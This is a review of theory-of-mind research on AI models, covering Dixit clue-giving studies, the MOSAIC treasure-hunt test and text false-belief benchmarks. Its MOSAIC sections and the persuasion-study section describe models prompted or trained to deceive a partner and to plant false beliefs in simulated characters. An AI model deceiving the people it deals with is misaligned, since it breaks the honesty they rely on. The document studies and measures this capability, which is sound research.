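The models' clues were tested against decoys that listeners had chosen after hearing the human clue. For example, the cards shown with the woman in the snow were the listeners' best matches for "Let it go", so a listener who held another picture of a cloaked figure had no particular reason to play it.

A model's description therefore had weaker competition than it would have in a game, while the human clue had the full competition. This makes the models' clues look more specific than they would in a real game. It probably also explains part of why the coders picked the right card 83% to 100% of the time from the models' clues under the minimal prompt, but 34% of the time from people's. Kommers and colleagues present the identical cards as a strength of the comparison and don't discuss this problem.

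It can't explain the whole result, because in Ahuja and colleagues' tournament the listeners did choose decoys for the model's own clue, and all of them still found the target in more than half of the rounds. A fairer comparison would give new listeners full hands of cards and let them pick decoys for each clue. The archive can't provide those hands because it records only the cards that people played.

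### What the social cognition prompt changed

The social cognition prompt improved calibration in all six models. The table gives average ratings under the minimal prompt, then under the social cognition prompt, along with how often the coders picked out the target.

| Clues by | Calibration | Figurativeness | Coders found the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.01 | 2.42 | 34% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 2.96 → 2.21 | 1.03 → 2.61 | 100% → 83% |
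| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.87 → 2.42 | 1.19 → 2.10 | 99% → 92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.86 → 2.43 | 1.18 → 1.97 | 99% → 95% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 2.70 → 2.38 | 1.41 → 2.33 | 95% → 93% |
| Kimi-VL | 2.52 → 2.21 | 1.48 → 2.32 | 83% → 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.43 → 2.07 | 1.94 → 2.55 | 97% → 87% |

GLM, which had the most room to improve, changed most. Gemma came closest to people, with 98% of its clues rated as calibrated, compared with 97% of human clues.

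The prompt combined three instructions: to consider the other players, to use figurative language and to aim for two correct votes out of four. Kommers and colleagues point out that they tested these only together, so the models' better clues don't show that the prompt made them think about other minds. Figurativeness rose sharply in all the models, so they certainly followed the instruction about language. A metaphor usually fits more cards than a description does, so this instruction could have improved calibration even if the models gave no thought to the other players. Testing each instruction in a separate prompt would show which ones mattered.

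However, figurative language wasn't enough to make clues well calibrated. GLM's clues were the most figurative in the study, even more than people's, but the coders still rated 12% of them as over-specific.

Comparing the models' clues with the numerical target helps show whether the models anticipated their listeners. A storyteller who wants two of four listeners to find the card should write clues that a typical listener solves about half the time. The coders solved between 72% and 95% of the models' clues. Weak decoys probably raised these figures, so they can't be used to measure how far the models missed the target, but they are no evidence that the models came near it.

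They also cast doubt on Gemma's apparent equality with people. The coders rated almost all of Gemma's clues and almost all of the human ones as calibrated, yet they found the target for 87% of Gemma's clues and 34% of the human ones. If four independent listeners were as accurate as the coders, at most 43% of Gemma's clues would have led some but not all of them to the target, compared with up to 80% of people's. The calibrated rating, the middle of the three-point scale, therefore seems to cover clues that would perform very differently in play. Gemma and both coders come from Google, so the coders may also have found Gemma's clues easier than people would.

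Explicitly asking the models for allusions had no detectable effect on their use of cultural references. The average situatedness rating was between 1.01 and 1.07 for every model under both prompts. The models may not have interpreted "allusions" as a request for references to films and songs. Kommers and colleagues suggest that information about the audience might produce more references than a general instruction.

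All of these results come from models with 9 to 35 billion parameters, which the researchers chose because each could run on a single graphics card. They switched off extended thinking in the models that have it, which could matter a great deal for a task that involves anticipating other people. In VS-Bench, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted other players' moves much better with its reasoning mode on. Kommers and colleagues ask whether a model such as Claude Fable 5 would have the same trouble, and think larger models could probably do the task in its current form.

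The models also had to write a clue for a card they hadn't chosen. A human storyteller picks one card from a hand of six, often because a good clue for it has already come to mind. Some cards may remind a player of *Frozen*, for example, and only people could wait for such a card. Letting the models choose from a hand first would remove this disadvantage.

### People playing against a model

After three practice rounds, Balepur and two co-authors played three games against GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the commercial models they considered.

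| Player | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 31 | 31 | 29 | 30.33 |
| Player 2 | 28 | 19 | 30 | 25.67 |
| Player 3 | 24 | 23 | 14 | 20.33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23 | 22 | 21 | 22.00 |

GPT-4o mini finished last once and third twice. Its average score was higher than player 3's only because player 3 did poorly in the third game, and player 3 finished higher on average. Three games are too few to rank the players, and the total scores again combine clues, votes and decoys.

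The votes suggest that GPT-4o mini understood clues much as the people did. When it and one of the authors voted on the same cards, they made the same choice 47% to 56% of the time, while the authors agreed with one another 35% to 61% of the time.

The models' clues were longer than people's, averaging 11.02 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 3.57. Balepur and colleagues describe the models' clues as literal, such as "Child reaching for the moon", whereas people made references such as "Rapunzel" or "Marceline from Adventure Time". They suspect that people find such references more fun, and that the references are harder to solve because the listener has to make an extra connection.

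They supported this with CLIPScore, a program that measures how closely a text matches a picture. The models' clues matched their cards more closely than people's did. This fits the pattern Kommers and colleagues found a year later. But a low match doesn't make a clue well calibrated. If a card shows a girl with very long hair in a tower, "Rapunzel" may score lower than a full description and still be obvious to every player.

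A bigger problem is that the prompt asked for a description, so the models' clues may have been literal partly because the models were following the instruction. The minimal prompt in the later study asked instead for a clue that "hints at" the target, and the models still described the picture.

GPT-4o mini fooled two of the three people once. Its clue was "A chef of creativity, mixing flavors from the past", and its stated reason was that the odd character on the card looked ready to "serve memories from a can". One person identified the model's card, and the other two voted for that person's decoy. The figurative clue worked, but a single round can't show whether the model expected the votes to split.

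### People judging the tournament models' clues

Mo and colleagues had five students rate clues by the six models in their tournament. The students saw the target and the other cards, and rated each clue from 1 to 5 on how clearly it led to the target and how creative it was.

A good Dixit clue should be neither obscure nor obvious, so the published "clarity" score is based on how close these ratings are to 3, not on their average. A rating of 3 counts as 1, a rating of 2 or 4 as 0.5, and a rating of 1 or 5 as 0. The score for a clue is the median of these values multiplied by the share of raters who gave neither a 1 nor a 5. If five raters give 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, the values are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The median is 0.5 and four of the five raters gave neither a 1 nor a 5, so the score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

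| Model | Clarity | Creativity | Successful clues in the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.387 | 0.536 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.310 | 0.488 | 31% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.295 | 0.574 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.484 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.188 | 0.243 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.104 | 0.212 | 14% |

The six models rank in the same order by clarity score as by success as storytellers, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. Mo and colleagues don't mention this match, but it is some of the best evidence that the tournament measured something real about the clues. The models' listeners in the tournament may have been copies that voted alike, whereas the clarity scores come from people. But a low clarity score could mean that a clue was either too vague or too obvious. The students also rated no human clues, so the scores can't show how far the models' clues are from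 people's.

The same evaluation does compare people and models as listeners. People picked the right card 71.6% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 70.2% and GPT-4o 68.7%. The models' percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 252, the number of questions in DixitBench, so people and models probably all answered those questions. If so, people were only slightly better than the best models at matching a clue with a picture. Any large difference between people and models in Dixit is more likely to be in the clues they give.

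### Poor judgement of the audience or a habit of description

There are two plausible explanations for the literal clues. The models may fail to predict how listeners will respond, for example that everyone will find the woman in the blue cloak. Or training may have given them a strong habit of describing pictures accurately, which they follow even when they could predict that it will make them lose the round. The first would be a failure of literal theory of mind, and the second a failure of functional theory of mind.

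The problem also appears outside Dixit, in a cooperative task. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, asked eight models to describe one object in a photograph so that another person could pick it out. The best model, GPT-4o, wrote long descriptions full of unnecessary detail, yet people found the right object only 59.8% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the descriptions were written by other people. Telling GPT-4o to be as brief as possible removed much of the excess but lowered its success rate to 51.7%.

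The models' descriptions were too hard to solve here and too easy in Dixit, but both would happen if a model described its target without considering the alternatives. The cards in Dixit show very different scenes, so almost any accurate description picks out one of them. In a photograph of a parade with several fire engines, "Red fire truck" is accurate but may not be enough to identify the target. People wrote "The fire truck farthest from the camera", which says less about how the truck looks but helps the listener find it.

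This could come from either a habit or a failure to consider the listener. Training experiments show that the habit, at least, can change. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) used eye-tracking recordings to train a copy of Molmo-7B-D, which also played in Balepur and colleagues' tournament, to predict where a person would look after each word of a description. They then had the original model describe objects in photographs and rewarded it according to whether the predicted gaze reached the right object. Some versions gave credit only for the words needed to get there. The descriptions shrank from 15.4 words to as few as 4.0, and human listeners' success rose from 75.2% to as much as 80.0%.

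When the reward depended on listeners that didn't predict gaze, success rose further, to as much as 86%, but the descriptions grew to as many as 24.4 words. The same model can therefore become terse or long-winded depending on what its training rewards. Wright and Suhr didn't test whether it could adjust to a new kind of listener without more training, so their result provides little evidence about its theory of mind.

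Results with the social cognition prompt also suggest that the plainest clues came from habit. When only a few sentences of instruction changed, GLM went from nearly always describing the picture to writing some of the most figurative clues in the study. It could therefore already write ambiguous clues, and even the minimal prompt had stated that not everyone should find the card.

Habit explains less well why the clues stayed so easy once the models had stopped using plain description and had a target of two correct votes. They then had to judge how many people would pick the right card from a metaphor, and they seem to have judged badly. They may have misjudged the listeners, or only how well the words fitted the picture. The models in DixitBench also found that fit hard to rate for one card at a time.

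The human clues aren't pure evidence of theory of mind either. Players on the website saw the same 84 cards repeatedly, and Hendrix and Spronck note that some references, such as "The Truman Show", came up often. A player can reuse a clue that worked in an earlier game without thinking about the current players.

Asking the models to predict the votes for their own clues would help distinguish between the two explanations, by showing whether GLM expected all four listeners to recognise the woman in the blue cloak.

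## An experiment in guiding or misleading a partner

A Dixit storyteller always has the same aim, so a clue that gives too much away could come from habit or from misjudging the listeners. In August 2026, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf instead changed a player's aim to see whether its behaviour changed too. In their test, MOSAIC, one player knows where a treasure is and must either help a partner find it or steer the partner away. They also varied whether that player was supposed to consider the partner's beliefs.

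### Two players and two boxes

Each trial takes place in a simulated 3D room with a light brown box and a dark brown box. A character called Marie knows which box holds the treasure. Her partner doesn't, and has to work it out from what she does and says, then walk up to a box. In the paper's examples, the two characters start at opposite ends of the room, facing each other, with the boxes between them, one on each side.

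A trial lasts ten rounds. In each round a model receives a picture of the room and a text list of facts, including where both characters are and which way they face, where the boxes are, and how much its character likes the other one and each box. The model then chooses a facial expression and whether to step in one of eight directions, turn towards something or stay put. In rounds 3, 6 and 9 the partner asks Marie a question and she answers. The same model appears to play both characters.

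Marie's list tells her whether she likes her partner. If she does, the prompt tells her to help, and if she doesn't, it says that she may mislead. The list also gives her an "order" of theory of mind. At order 0 she ignores what her partner believes, and at order 1 she takes it into account. This gives four conditions, each with its own predicted outcome:

| | Order 0 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | Partner finds the treasure | Partner finds the treasure |
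| **Competitive** | Partner finds the treasure | Partner goes to the wrong box |

Every model played 50 trials in each condition, with the treasure placed at random.

### One competitive trial played both ways

At order 0, a competitive Marie is predicted to give away the treasure's location, even though she doesn't want her partner to win. If the treasure is in the light box, Marie likes that box, so she walks towards it and looks at it with pleasure, without considering what her partner will conclude. The partner sees which box attracts her, goes there and takes the treasure.

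At order 1, Marie realises that her partner will go wherever she seems to want to go. So she acts as if she prefers the dark box, or frowns at the light one, and says the dark box is the better choice. The partner goes to the dark box and finds nothing. Marie has given her partner a false belief about where the treasure is, much like Sally's about the marble.

Misleading the partner therefore requires both a reason to deceive and some thought about the partner's beliefs. If either is missing, the partner should find the treasure. None of the Dixit studies varied the two separately. Kommers and colleagues' social cognition prompt, for example, combined an instruction to consider the other players with one to use figurative language.

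However, a language model may not behave as this theory predicts Marie will. A capable model playing a Marie who dislikes her partner might lie at order 0 as well, since the prompt allows it, and MOSAIC would count that as a failure. The instruction is also vague. Marie is supposed to match her strategy to her order of theory of mind, but the only example describes a gullible player at order 0, who "has no suspicion of others' intentions and totally believes them", and doesn't explain how to plan a deception. A model that behaves the same at both orders may simply not have understood what the number meant.

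### How MOSAIC scores a trial

The main score is the share of trials that end as predicted. The published figures imply that a trial counts as a failure if the partner reaches neither box. Four other measures describe what happened along the way:

- The movement score shows whether Marie spent most rounds closer to the treasure or to the other box. A trial counts as +1 for the treasure and −1 for the other box, and the score is the average.
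- The gaze score does the same for where she looked. If she looked at a box with a negative expression, it counts as pointing to the other box, because people tend to read a frown as dislike.
- The expression score is the share of rounds in which her face showed any emotion.
- The signal-following score compares the partner's choice with the box that Marie's movement and gaze indicated. It is +1 if they match, −1 if they don't and 0 if there was no clear signal or no choice, again averaged over the trials.

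None of these measures includes speech, even though an honest answer from Marie would be enough to solve any cooperative trial.

### Unclear signals and partners who ignored clear ones

The paper reports 13 models in its abstract and 16 in its conclusion, but its tables name 15. Eleven are vision-language models from the LLaVA, Qwen-VL, InternVL and MiniCPM families. The others are the text-only Llama 8B, a hybrid system called PCM-LLM, and two versions of InternVL that the researchers trained further. Leaving out those two versions gives the 13 in the abstract.

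With 50 trials, a model needs at least 33 predicted outcomes to do significantly better than a coin toss. Only PCM-LLM did so, and it did so in all four conditions. The table shows the scores of PCM-LLM and the seven untrained models whose scores differed significantly from 0.5 in at least one condition. A dash means the difference was not significant.

| Model | Cooperative, order 0 | Cooperative, order 1 | Competitive, order 0 | Competitive, order 1 |
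|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCM-LLM | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-VL 8B | 0.32 | – | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| InternVL 4B | 0.26 | – | 0.30 | – |
| InternVL 8B | – | – | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| InternVL 1B | – | – | – | 0.28 |
| LLaVA 13B | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-VL 2B | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| LLaVA 7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Yan and colleagues interpret scores well below 0.5 as a systematic tendency to do the opposite of what the theory predicts, but this can't be right for the lowest-scoring models. LLaVA 7B scored zero both when the partner should find the treasure and when it should miss it, which makes sense only if the partner never reached a box. They note that in most trials with the weakest models, the partner reached neither box.

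Most models gave no consistent signal as Marie. MiniCPM 8B often turned her towards the right box when cooperating at order 1 (a gaze score of 0.50), but she hardly moved. Her face showed emotion in over 72% of rounds in every condition, which gave the partner little information about where to go. Five models made Marie's face more expressive when she was cooperating than when she was competing, so her motive affected their choices, but this didn't change the outcome.

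InternVL 14B was the clearest exception. Its Marie usually moved and looked towards the treasure, especially when cooperating, but its signal-following score was close to zero because her partner didn't respond. Qwen-VL 4B had the same problem. In the competitive conditions its movement scores were 0.82 and 0.72, but the partner's choices were almost unrelated to where Marie went.

One possible reason is that the models are poor at seeing where people are looking. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) asked models to mark where a person in a photograph was looking. Qwen3-VL-8B was off by 30.7° on average, while a human annotator was off by 11.0°. On a subset of the photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by 16.4°. Models also tend to judge gaze by the direction of the head instead of the eyes, according to *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025).

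But the text in MOSAIC gave Marie's position and direction as coordinates, so the partner didn't need to read them from the picture. Blanking out the picture had no consistent effect on the outcomes of the two models Yan and colleagues tested this way. In one example, Marie's coordinates changed over three consecutive rounds, but the partner never mentioned the change in its written reasoning and took the same step, forward and to the left, every time.

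Some failures have a simpler cause, confusing left and right, that has little to do with understanding other minds. In another example, the partner stands between the boxes and decides to go to the dark one on its left, but the model outputs a step to the right. Marie makes the same kind of mistake in a different trial, when she means to hint at the light box but steps towards the dark one. A model that confuses left and right will fail here even if it understands its partner perfectly. Yan and colleagues don't say how often this happened.

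Speech often failed to make up for weak signals. In a cooperative trial with Qwen-VL 8B, Marie correctly told her partner that the treasure was in the light box. The partner acknowledged this but didn't change its preferences, and took a single step towards the dark box. In a trial with InternVL 14B, the partner turned towards the box Marie had named, but too late to reach it. Marie had told both partners the answer, so neither needed to infer a hidden belief.

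### How a favourite box can look like success

Suppose the partner always walks to the dark box. The treasure is there about half the time, so the partner finds it in about 25 of the 50 trials and misses it in the other 25, whatever Marie does. The model then scores around 0.5 in all four conditions. In the competitive condition at order 1, the 25 misses look like successful deceptions, even if Marie stood still. If the treasure happened to be in the light box 30 times, there would appear to be 30 successful deceptions.

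Yan and colleagues therefore also report how often the partner chose its more common box, and test whether its choices depended on where the treasure was. For PCM-LLM, the choices clearly depended on the treasure's location in all four conditions. In about 40 tests on the other systems, two results were significant, which is roughly what chance would produce. A partner's choices can be independent of the treasure because it favours one box, but also because it wanders with no fixed direction, as InternVL 2B seems to have done.

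With InternVL 1B, a fixed movement habit produced the negative signal-following score expected from a successful liar. Both characters tended to move forward and to their right, without reacting to each other. Because they faced each other, this took them to opposite sides of the room, so the partner regularly chose the box that Marie had moved away from.

A trial can also count as a deception when Marie has been honest. In a competitive trial at order 1 with Qwen-VL 4B, she walked towards the dark box, which held the treasure, and confirmed in all three answers that the treasure was there. The partner agreed but went to the light box by mistake, and the trial counts as a success because this is the predicted outcome.

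### A system with a hand-built model of other minds

PCM-LLM combines a language model with the Projective Consciousness Model, a program that simulates how a character sees and values its surroundings. It comes from the same group as MOSAIC, and Yan's CV lists a 2025 preprint about it by the same three people. The language model handles only the conversation, turning what the other character says into changes in preferences. The hand-built program decides how the character moves, where it looks and what expression it shows.

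*Combining the Projective Consciousness Model and Virtual Humans for Immersive Psychological Research* (Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perhtuis and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the program. To choose a move, a character imagines several sequences of moves and how the room would look after each step. It values each object according to how much it likes the object and how large the object would appear, so nearby things matter more. An object's weight grows with the fourth root of its share of the view, so something filling a sixteenth of the view has half the weight of something filling all of it. The character then chooses the sequence that brings it closest to things it likes and leaves it least uncertain about its surroundings.

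At order 1, the character assumes the other character is at order 0 and also runs this calculation for the other to predict its moves. At order 2, it can treat the other as order 0 or 1. If the other does something unexpected, the character looks for the preferences and order that would best explain the behaviour.

In one competitive trial at order 1, the treasure was in the light box. PCM-LLM's Marie walked towards it but looked displeased in rounds 4 and 7. She refused to answer the first question, answered the second by saying she preferred the dark box, and dodged the third. Her partner grew steadily keener on the dark box and chose it.

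PCM-LLM's results depended on its order. When it competed at order 0, it led the partner to the treasure in 46 of 50 trials, and its signal-following score was 0.90. When it competed at order 1, the partner went to the wrong box in 35 of 50 trials, and the score fell to −0.44. The motive and the rest of the program were the same, so the difference must come from simulating the partner.

This also shows that the test can be solved with the signals available. Yan and colleagues also suggest that explicitly linking beliefs to actions is sufficient for tasks like this, but that claim is harder to support. At order 0, PCM-LLM succeeded in 90% of cooperative trials and 92% of competitive ones without modeling the partner's beliefs. The vision-language models failed in those conditions too, so they must have lacked something more basic, such as reliable movement or attention to the other character's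 actions.

PCM-LLM also had an advantage because the task closely matched its design. In the 2023 study, the characters had preferences, showed emotions and moved around a virtual room with two vending machines, one more attractive than the other. They inferred each other's preferences from facial expressions, orientation and movement. When PCM-LLM plays both parts in MOSAIC, Marie and her partner make these inferences by the same rules, so a frown at a box means the same thing to both. Neither study tested people, so it is unknown whether a person would read the frown that way.

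The significance tests for the movement score and the signal-following score also need correcting. Their values are identical throughout, although one score describes Marie and the other depends on her partner, so one set is probably a copying error.

### Training models to copy it

Yan and colleagues trained the 8B and 14B versions of InternVL on examples of PCM-LLM's play. The models learned to reproduce what PCM-LLM did in individual rounds, but both did worse in the cooperative conditions after training. The 14B model, playing Marie, now often moved away from the treasure when it was supposed to be helping.

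The best result was in the competitive condition at order 1, where the 8B model's score rose from about 0.4 to 0.7. (These two figures seem to leave out trials in which the partner reached neither box.) This improvement may have nothing to do with Marie's intentions or with learning to deceive, because the model's partner also missed the treasure more often when Marie was cooperating. The signal-following scores were negative in every condition for both trained models. A partner that often ends up at the wrong box will score well in the one condition where that is the predicted outcome.

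Copying single moves may be the wrong way to teach this, because a step towards the dark box can be a helpful hint or part of a lie, depending on where the treasure is and what Marie has already said. Yan and colleagues suggest rewarding the model at the end of the trial instead, based on which box the partner chose. Singh and colleagues trained their speaker on picture descriptions in a similar way, and it learned to say things that one listener would understand and another would not.

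### Larger models planting beliefs in text

None of the models in MOSAIC had more than 15 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave larger models a related task in text. The models had to give characters particular beliefs by controlling what the characters saw. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, a model could let him see her there, send him out and then move her.

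The study had 600 tasks, of which 440 required at least one false belief. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the same beliefs arose and asked the models questions about it. The percentages below come from the published counts for the 440 false-belief tasks:

| Model | Created the beliefs | Answered all the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
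| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

Three of the models could usually say what the characters believed but had much more trouble bringing those beliefs about. GPT-5 did not show this gap between literal and functional theory of mind. Forty people also did the tasks, using a click-and-drag interface. GPT-5 was the only model to outperform them, although its results varied more between settings such as a hotel and a military base. The people and all the models did better when the beliefs were true. PCM-LLM was likewise better at helping its partner than at misleading it.

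This task is easier than MOSAIC in two important ways. The characters always go where the model sends them, so the model doesn't have to steer a body around a room. A program also updates the characters' beliefs according to what they have seen, so they can't overlook a signal. GPT-5's result shows that a larger model can plan how to create a false belief, but not that it could create one through movement and expression.

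Strong models can still struggle when they have to act in a simulated space. *EnactToM*, a 2026 benchmark, has 300 tasks set in a 3D household, where agents hold private information and can communicate only in limited ways. All seven frontier models tested scored at or near zero on its hard tasks. *EnactToM* formally checks that every task can be solved and how many levels of belief it requires, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the models failed at reasoning about beliefs or at another part of the task.

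## Theory-of-mind tests in text: questions and word games

Text tests don't require a model to interpret a picture or steer a character around a room, so a failure has fewer possible causes. In most of these tests, the model answers questions about a short story, but in a few newer ones it plays word games with rules similar to Dixit's.

### False-belief stories

The first tests for language models borrowed stories that psychologists tell children. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and the model has to complete a sentence about what she believes the bag contains. Another replaces the marble in the Sally and Anne story with a cat. John puts the cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box.

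Michal Kosinski found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of such tasks, a score that *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) equates with a nine-year-old's. For a later version of the study, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many tasks as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

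Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to the two stories that changed the correct answer. GPT-3.5 mostly still gave the original answer. The percentages are the probabilities it assigned to the wrong word.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate (95%) |
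| Sam can't read | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate (87%) |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it (94%) |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | Where he left it (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Where he left it (97%) |
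| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is where John left it (99%) |

In the version with the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn when Ullman asked what Sam would love eating, but just adding an extra space before one of the sentences changed its answer to chocolate.

According to Kosinski, either the models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman rejects both options. He argues that a test can be valid for people and still be weak evidence about a machine, because we judge a mind partly by how it probably reaches its answers. He compares the models to a machine that answers 100 simple multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but the one failure suggests that it memorised the other answers.

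### Scores since 2025

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones handle most of these changes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. All four solved every first-order Sally-Anne story, and all but Grok-3-mini solved every second-order one. To test Ullman's changes, de Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new items, since the models might have seen the published ones in training.

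With its reasoning mode on, Claude got full marks on 10 of the 14 items and none on the other four. With the mode off, it earned half the available marks. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With the mode off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box holds shoes, saying the label would override his memory, but it corrected itself when asked why.

The four items that Claude failed had transparent containers or an object lying on something instead of in it. GPT-5 got half marks on two of them, and the other models scored zero. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these changes are trivial only for someone who can picture the scene.

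The models may also fail because they have learned to expect a false belief. In one of the failed items, Lin moves a flower from a chest to a suitcase while Adu is at school. In its reasoning, Claude labels this "a classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room, but the list of events in Claude's reasoning doesn't mention Adu doing so. Someone who walks in expecting a flower on the chest may well look there first, so the answer isn't clearly wrong.

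Older results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce give this explanation more support. They come from a reworded version of ToMi, a set of Sally-Anne stories. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), ToMi's designers created the original stories after finding that programs could exploit regularities in earlier tests.

| Model (2024 to early 2025) | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
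|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

In the true-belief stories, the character knows where the object is. A model that always named the original location would answer every false-belief question correctly but do very badly on the true-belief questions. The two reasoning models came close to this pattern, so their near-perfect false-belief scores are poor evidence that they tracked who had seen what.

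Some of the best current scores come from methods that guide a model through each character's perspective. In June 2026, *Mind the Perspective* reported up to 99.50% on 400 questions from BigToM, whose stories are closer to ordinary prose. Half of those questions concern true beliefs, so a model that always assumed a false belief would not score well. The same method reached 97.53% on 324 belief questions from FANToM, which uses conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss part of what is said.

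FANToM also has questions about who knows a piece of information and who could answer a question about it. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores on these questions of 80.0% for its own method and 87.5% for people. Both figures are averages over individual questions. People score noticeably lower on a stricter measure of whether their answers are consistent across questions.

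GPT-5 needed no such help on a test of the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to let what they know affect their estimate of what someone else believes. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked models how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief and 0% to the one that held the object. GPT-4o gave the first container only 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

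### What happens inside a model that passes

Models may have seen many false-belief stories in training. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a 2025 study that generated new stories by varying who enters, leaves, talks and moves things. On stories selected to be difficult for models, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time. That is a worst-case figure, but it shows that a model with a high average score could still fail on most of the difficult stories.

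Sahin and colleagues studied how two models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, solve the standard stories. They examined the model's 1,920 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model produces its answer. They wrote pairs of nearly identical stories in which Alice either looks away while an object moves or keeps watching. They then copied a single head's output from one story into the other and measured how far the answer shifted.

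Two groups of attention heads stood out. Heads in the middle layers respond to whether Alice's belief still matches the world, and heads in later layers retrieve the old or the new location accordingly.

The researchers repeated the test with outdated photographs, as in Zaitchik's control for the Sally-Anne story, and with Python code. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps its old values when `a` changes, while `b = a` gives the same list a second name. Mostly the same middle-layer heads mattered in all three tasks. Across all heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.87 with those for code.

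The signal also transferred between tasks. Sahin and colleagues took the average difference in activity between outdated and up-to-date photographs and added it to these heads while the model read a belief story. This shifted the answer at least as strongly as the difference taken from belief stories did. Transfer from belief stories to code was weaker, with 36% of the effect of code's own signal.

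If a model solves the photograph task and the Sally-Anne story with the same components, passing the story shows that it can keep an outdated record separate from the current facts. Tracking beliefs requires this ability, and a general mechanism may provide it well. Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models also do something specific to beliefs, but the test can't detect whether they do.

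### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Story questions measure literal theory of mind, because the model only has to describe or predict someone else. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that this is the wrong thing to measure in language models. We assume that people who can predict a partner will use the prediction when they act, but a language model may answer a question about its partner correctly and then choose a move without using the answer.

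They measure literal theory of mind by how often a model predicts its partner's action. For functional theory of mind they use regret, the reward that the best response would have earned minus the reward the model actually earned, added up over *T* rounds:

regret = Σ (*r\*ₜ* − *rₜ*), for *t* = 1 to *T*

One of their games is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper, which earns 1 point per round. A player who picks the three moves equally often averages 0, a regret of 1 point per round.

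| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama 2's predictions about its partner were wrong in 3.2% of rounds. Acting on a wrong prediction lowers the score by 1 point if it leads to a tie and by 2 if it leads to a loss. If both are equally likely, these errors would add 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048 points of regret per round. Llama 2's actual regret was twenty times that, almost the same as for random play.

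Playing the three moves equally often, as Llama 2 does, gives up nearly every available point against an opponent that has played rock fifty times in a row. It can be defended as the equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, and Riemer and colleagues accept that it makes sense against an ideal opponent.

The prediction scores are also somewhat suspect. A language model that has just read "rock" dozens of times will naturally produce "rock" next, whether or not the word stands for someone's choice. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6% when the researchers asked for the prediction as a question, and to 33.5%, the level of guessing, when they also told it to reason step by step. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between continuing a pattern and reasoning of any kind.

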